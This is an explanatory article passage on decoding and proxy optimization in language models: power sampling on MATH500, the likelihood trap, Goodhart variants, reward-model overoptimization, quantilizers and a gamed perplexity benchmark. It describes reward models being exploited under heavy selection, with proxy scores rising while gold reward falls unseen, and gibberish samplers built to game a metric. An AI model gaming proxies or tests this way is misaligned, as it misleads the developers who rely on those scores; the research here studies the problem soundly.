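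Nobody can compute the sharpened probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximated them. Their method repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

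| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Most of the gain came from lowering the temperature, but power sampling added several more points. Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best on MATH500 and cautioned that maximizing likelihood outright isn't necessarily optimal. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 comparisons.

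However, it is doubtful that these methods sample from the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that they behave more like a search for probable text. A much cruder method did almost as well. It writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. On MATH500, the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this method, compared with 70.6% with Power-SMC and 63.1% with low temperature.

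Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. After this training, the base model gave answers that were far too short. The faster samplers had avoided this problem only because they never reached the sharpened distribution, much as beam search translates well because it usually fails to find the most probable translation. Training worked better on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, whose score rose from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA.

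Sharpening can also make results worse when the final answer is chosen by a vote among several answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared votes among ordinary samples with votes under sharpening at α = 4. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.2, and one leads to a wrong answer with a probability of 0.3. The right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.3. But if each probability is raised to the fourth power, the wrong answer has 63% of the total for these four. The most probable text may therefore not contain the most probable answer, and a person with a mathematics problem wants the answer. MBR can beat maximization in translation for the same reason, which may be the best single argument that the mode is the wrong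 target.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026), the broadest study of the question, tested eight decoding methods on six benchmarks with Qwen and Olmo models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Within a benchmark, a model's more probable answers were usually correct more often. The link was strongest on MATH500 and tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. The main exception was a test of following precise instructions, where base models' more probable answers were correct less often.

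A decoder, however, has to choose among answers to the same question. When Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to each prompt, the correlations between probability and correctness centered on zero, and the average was positive only on MATH500. Much of the link within a benchmark probably exists because a model is both confident and right on easy questions. Weighting votes by probability usually did worse than counting them equally.

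Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable text, but lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks. The abstract of the conference version by Zenn and Geiping is more favorable to power sampling. It reports that power sampling often gives answers that are both more probable and more correct, while beam search and picking the most probable of N samples often give more probable but less correct ones.

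Models trained on human preferences show a similar difference between individual texts and averages. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They collected 50,000 answers to 1,000 prompts, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. For each answer, they recorded the reward and the log-likelihood under the model before preference training. Individual answers with higher log-likelihood tended to have higher rewards (a correlation of 0.38), but large batches with higher average log-likelihood tended to have lower average rewards (a correlation of −0.93).

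The typical set explains how this can happen. In theory, preference training gives a text x the log-probability

log q(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β + constant

where p is the original model, r is the reward and β sets how far training may move the model from p. In a large batch of samples from q, the average of log q(x) is almost fixed, just as nearly every long run of the coin has about 60% heads. If the average of log p(x) is higher in one batch than in another, the average reward has to be lower. This holds even if better answers are individually more probable.

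The theory alone doesn't guarantee such a strong correlation, because the derivation covers batches drawn in one way, while the measurement pools batches drawn in 25 ways. Quality here also means a reward model's score, and people may judge the text differently.

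## The likelihood trap as an example of extremal Goodhart

Whether the fault is in the models or in the choice of target, log-likelihood is a decent guide to quality over most of its range but a very poor one at the top. Other measures fail in a similar way when people optimize hard for them. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target."

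*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters pupils' grades. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting high scorers on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raised their scores. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme scores, where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

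The likelihood trap closely fits the definition of extremal Goodhart. The proxy is log-likelihood, the goal is text that people rate highly, and the optimizer is the decoding method. No one is gaming the proxy, and a decoder set to find the most probable text does find it, or comes close. This classification is an inference from the definition and the ratings, but Zhang and colleagues similarly describe likelihood as a good proxy that does badly when naively maximized.

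### Why noise is not enough

Suppose that quality and the error in the proxy both follow bell curves, vary by the same amount and have nothing to do with each other. A text that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in quality. A text that scores 10 points above average is 5 points better. Half of every gain is illusory, but a higher score still means a better text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which in words is

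expected quality = average quality + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this sort shrinks the gains from selection without ever turning them into losses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ratings fell.

The rule assumes that very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of over-optimizing a proxy depends heavily on how common such errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the proxy is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Expected quality can then rise with the proxy at first and fall later, much like the rating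 curve.

Translation helps to rule out the possibility that the model's errors are unrelated to quality. If they were unrelated, the texts above any given score would be at least as good, on average, as texts overall, however large the errors were. But Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search often returned an empty translation, which is far worse than average, so the errors there must be related to quality. Zhang and colleagues' 30-token continuations are less clear evidence, because their raters still preferred greedy text to plain samples.

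### A faulty gauge or a different climate

Manheim and Garrabrant use wind to show how a proxy can fail at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, which changes the relationship between the reading and the damage. A relationship can also change when the measurements are accurate, as the one between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

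The rival explanations of the trap differ in much the same way. If models are at fault, GPT-2 is like the gauge, and the probabilities it gives loops and empty outputs are wrong. If the mode is the wrong target, the probabilities may be right, and a few stock outputs really are more probable than any single good text. Extremal Goodhart covers both cases, so calling the trap an example of it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

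The second possibility makes the trap an unusual example, because a log-likelihood can measure probability perfectly and still be a bad thing to maximize. People normally worry that a proxy will give a false reading, as when a pupil who has learned little gets a high test score.

### How hard to select

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and optimizing too hard leads away from them. The likelihood trap fits this general pattern well.

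Zhang and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of the probability lay beyond the turning point in their ratings. If the share were 0.5%, plain sampling would land there about once in 200 tries. The chance rises if someone draws several samples and keeps the most probable. It is about 5% with 10 samples, 39% with 100, and over 99% with 1,000. Searching directly for the most probable text leads to the same region.

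AI safety researchers have proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction and picks one of those at random. Keeping the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely as before, so if disasters were very rare among the original options, they remain fairly rare. The table shows what would happen if a quantilizer ranked GPT-2's samples by likelihood.

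| Texts kept | Share beyond the turning point |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.5% |
| Top 10% | 5% |
| Top 1% | 50% |
| Top 0.5% | 100% |

This is about the worst case for a quantilizer, since all the texts it should avoid are at the very top of the ranking. The top 10% would still be a sensible choice here, but nobody could know that without first collecting human ratings. (Text just past the turning point isn't necessarily bad, either. Ratings start to fall there from their highest level.)

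One setting also probably would not suit every prompt. The 0.5% figure comes from a histogram for a single prompt, and for some other prompts nearly half of GPT-2's samples lay past the same point. If the turning point were the same for those prompts, even the top 10% of samples would all lie past it.

### A cap on likelihood

Based on their curve, Zhang and colleagues tried favoring probable text while capping its likelihood at the turning point. Their method, selective sampling, draws a continuation by plain sampling and discards it if its log-likelihood is above the cap. Otherwise, the method keeps the text with a probability that rises as its log-likelihood approaches the cap. It draws again after each rejection. At a temperature of 0.5, it always keeps a text exactly at the cap, keeps one whose log-likelihood is 2 lower about 14% of the time, and keeps one that is 10 lower about once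 in 22,000 tries. Apart from the cap, this is the same sharpening of whole texts that Karan and Du later used on mathematics problems.

Selective sampling consistently did worse than temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, although judging by the rating curve alone, it should have produced excellent text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The single cap removed many of the better samples for some prompts. They also suspected that methods that choose token by token do something useful besides raising the likelihood of the whole text. To test this, they paired texts with the same total log-likelihood from different methods. Raters clearly preferred text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to equally probable plain samples, but the results for the other methods were less clear.

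Two 30-token texts can both have a log-likelihood of −70 even if all the tokens in one are mildly surprising, while the other has 28 predictable tokens and two very unlikely ones. Token-by-token methods seldom choose such unlikely tokens, but selective sampling uses only the total log-likelihood, so it can't distinguish the two texts.

This second problem arises below the cap, so it isn't extremal Goodhart. Likelihood was an imperfect proxy even over its ordinary range, and removing the top of the scale didn't change that.

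### Reward models

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with a proxy designed to measure quality. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked the gold reward of those answers.

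It went up at first and later came down. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual output, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (Precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held.

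They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selecting hard for high reward will then produce answers that are much too long. They argue partly by elimination, since simple noise would have kept the gold reward rising. They acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also be responsible, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's later proof makes that a serious alternative.

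Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined less under selection. More training data also helped. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, but this had only the same effect as stopping the optimization early. These experiments used GPT-3 models from 2022, and the gold reward was a model's score, so the exact constants are a poor guide to how people react to current systems.

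### A benchmark that rewards gibberish

Researchers have also turned predictability into a target when they compare diffusion language models, which start from a corrupted text and revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It is usually infeasible to calculate the probability that such a model gives a text, so researchers generate samples and measure their perplexity under another model, typically GPT-2 Large. They call this generative perplexity and count lower scores as better.

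Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that a system gets the best possible score by always producing the text that the scoring model rates most probable. They also built four samplers that need no training and produce gibberish. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma and "the", and repeats the list until the passage is 1,024 tokens long.

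The table compares this list with real web text and some of the trained models. The human ratings use the Elo system from chess, which converts paired comparisons into scores. Nine people made the comparisons, using 35-word openings.

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1459 |
| Repeated list | 19.6 | not rated |
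| Plaid | 20.7 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1628 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 1349 |

The list probably scores well for the same reason that loops are probable. If GPT-2 predicted the repeats perfectly, the first 400 tokens could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole passage would still score 19.6. On a second dataset with shorter passages, a repeated list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than real text at 56.9 or the best trained model at 72.1. (The conference abstract of *Hacking Generative Perplexity* claims record scores on both datasets, but in the later version CoBit-M is slightly ahead on web text.)

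Researchers usually guard against repetition by also reporting how varied the tokens within each sample are. The list of 400 tokens easily passes this check because its tokens are more varied than those in real text.

Franca and Tong conclude that generative perplexity is an unreliable measure of quality. But the rank correlation between lower generative perplexity and higher human ratings, calculated from their figures for the 12 trained models, is 0.66, almost the same as the 0.67 they report for the AI judge they recommend. The biggest exception is CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 but ranked ninth in human ratings. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.89.

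So the proxy worked quite well until the extreme, as extremal Goodhart would predict. But there were only 300 comparisons, and dropping the worst-fitting model after seeing the results makes any correlation look stronger.

### The argument over search and faces

People concerned with AI safety disagree about what to learn from such failures. One argument compares language models with chess programs, which usually play better when they look further ahead. Searching through more continuations does not similarly improve a language model's writing if the search ranks texts by likelihood, because it eventually ends in a loop, no matter how good the opening is or how much computing power is available. Some find this troubling because it seems to leave unclear what the likelihood means.

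The evidence supports the first part of this argument. A little search helped in translation, but Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search, the deepest possible, did far worse than beam search. The puzzle about meaning is less serious, because likelihood is an estimate of how often a text would occur, and on the Bayesian account of loops, it is correct to predict more repetition after several repeats. A search could also use a different score, such as a reward model's, but it would then face the problem that Gao and colleagues measured.

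A related dispute is about whether human values are fragile, so that an AI whose goals omitted one component, such as a dislike of boredom, might create a future that people would find nearly worthless. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learned human values as well as these systems learned faces might therefore be close enough to avoid that outcome.

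Critics objected that the generators weren't being used to find the most face-like image possible. The systems Grace had in mind train a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which scores how likely an image is to be real. Adjusting an image to maximize the discriminator's score would probably produce something grotesque.

Defenders of the analogy answered that people don't use image generators this way. A generator draws samples from the distribution it has learned, and a better generator makes them more realistic rather than more extreme. The critics replied that imitating human actions gives roughly human results, and that an AI meant to achieve much more than people can has to search for plans that score well, which brings the optimization back.

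The defenders also replied that a planner could sample from realistic plans that are likely to succeed, and that developers could keep retraining the judge as the planner improved. Gao and colleagues' formulas give some support to retraining. They calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold reward. But they didn't run the experiment.

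The likelihood trap supports the factual claims on both sides, since GPT-2 wrote fairly naturally with nucleus sampling but repeated itself when decoding maximized likelihood. It is weaker evidence about an AI that pursues learned values, because developers train language models to predict text rather than judge it. Reward models, which are a closer comparison, also failed under heavy selection, but the larger ones failed less.

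The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A reader can tell at once that a translation is empty or that a university's name has appeared thirty times. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not have noticed the failure.
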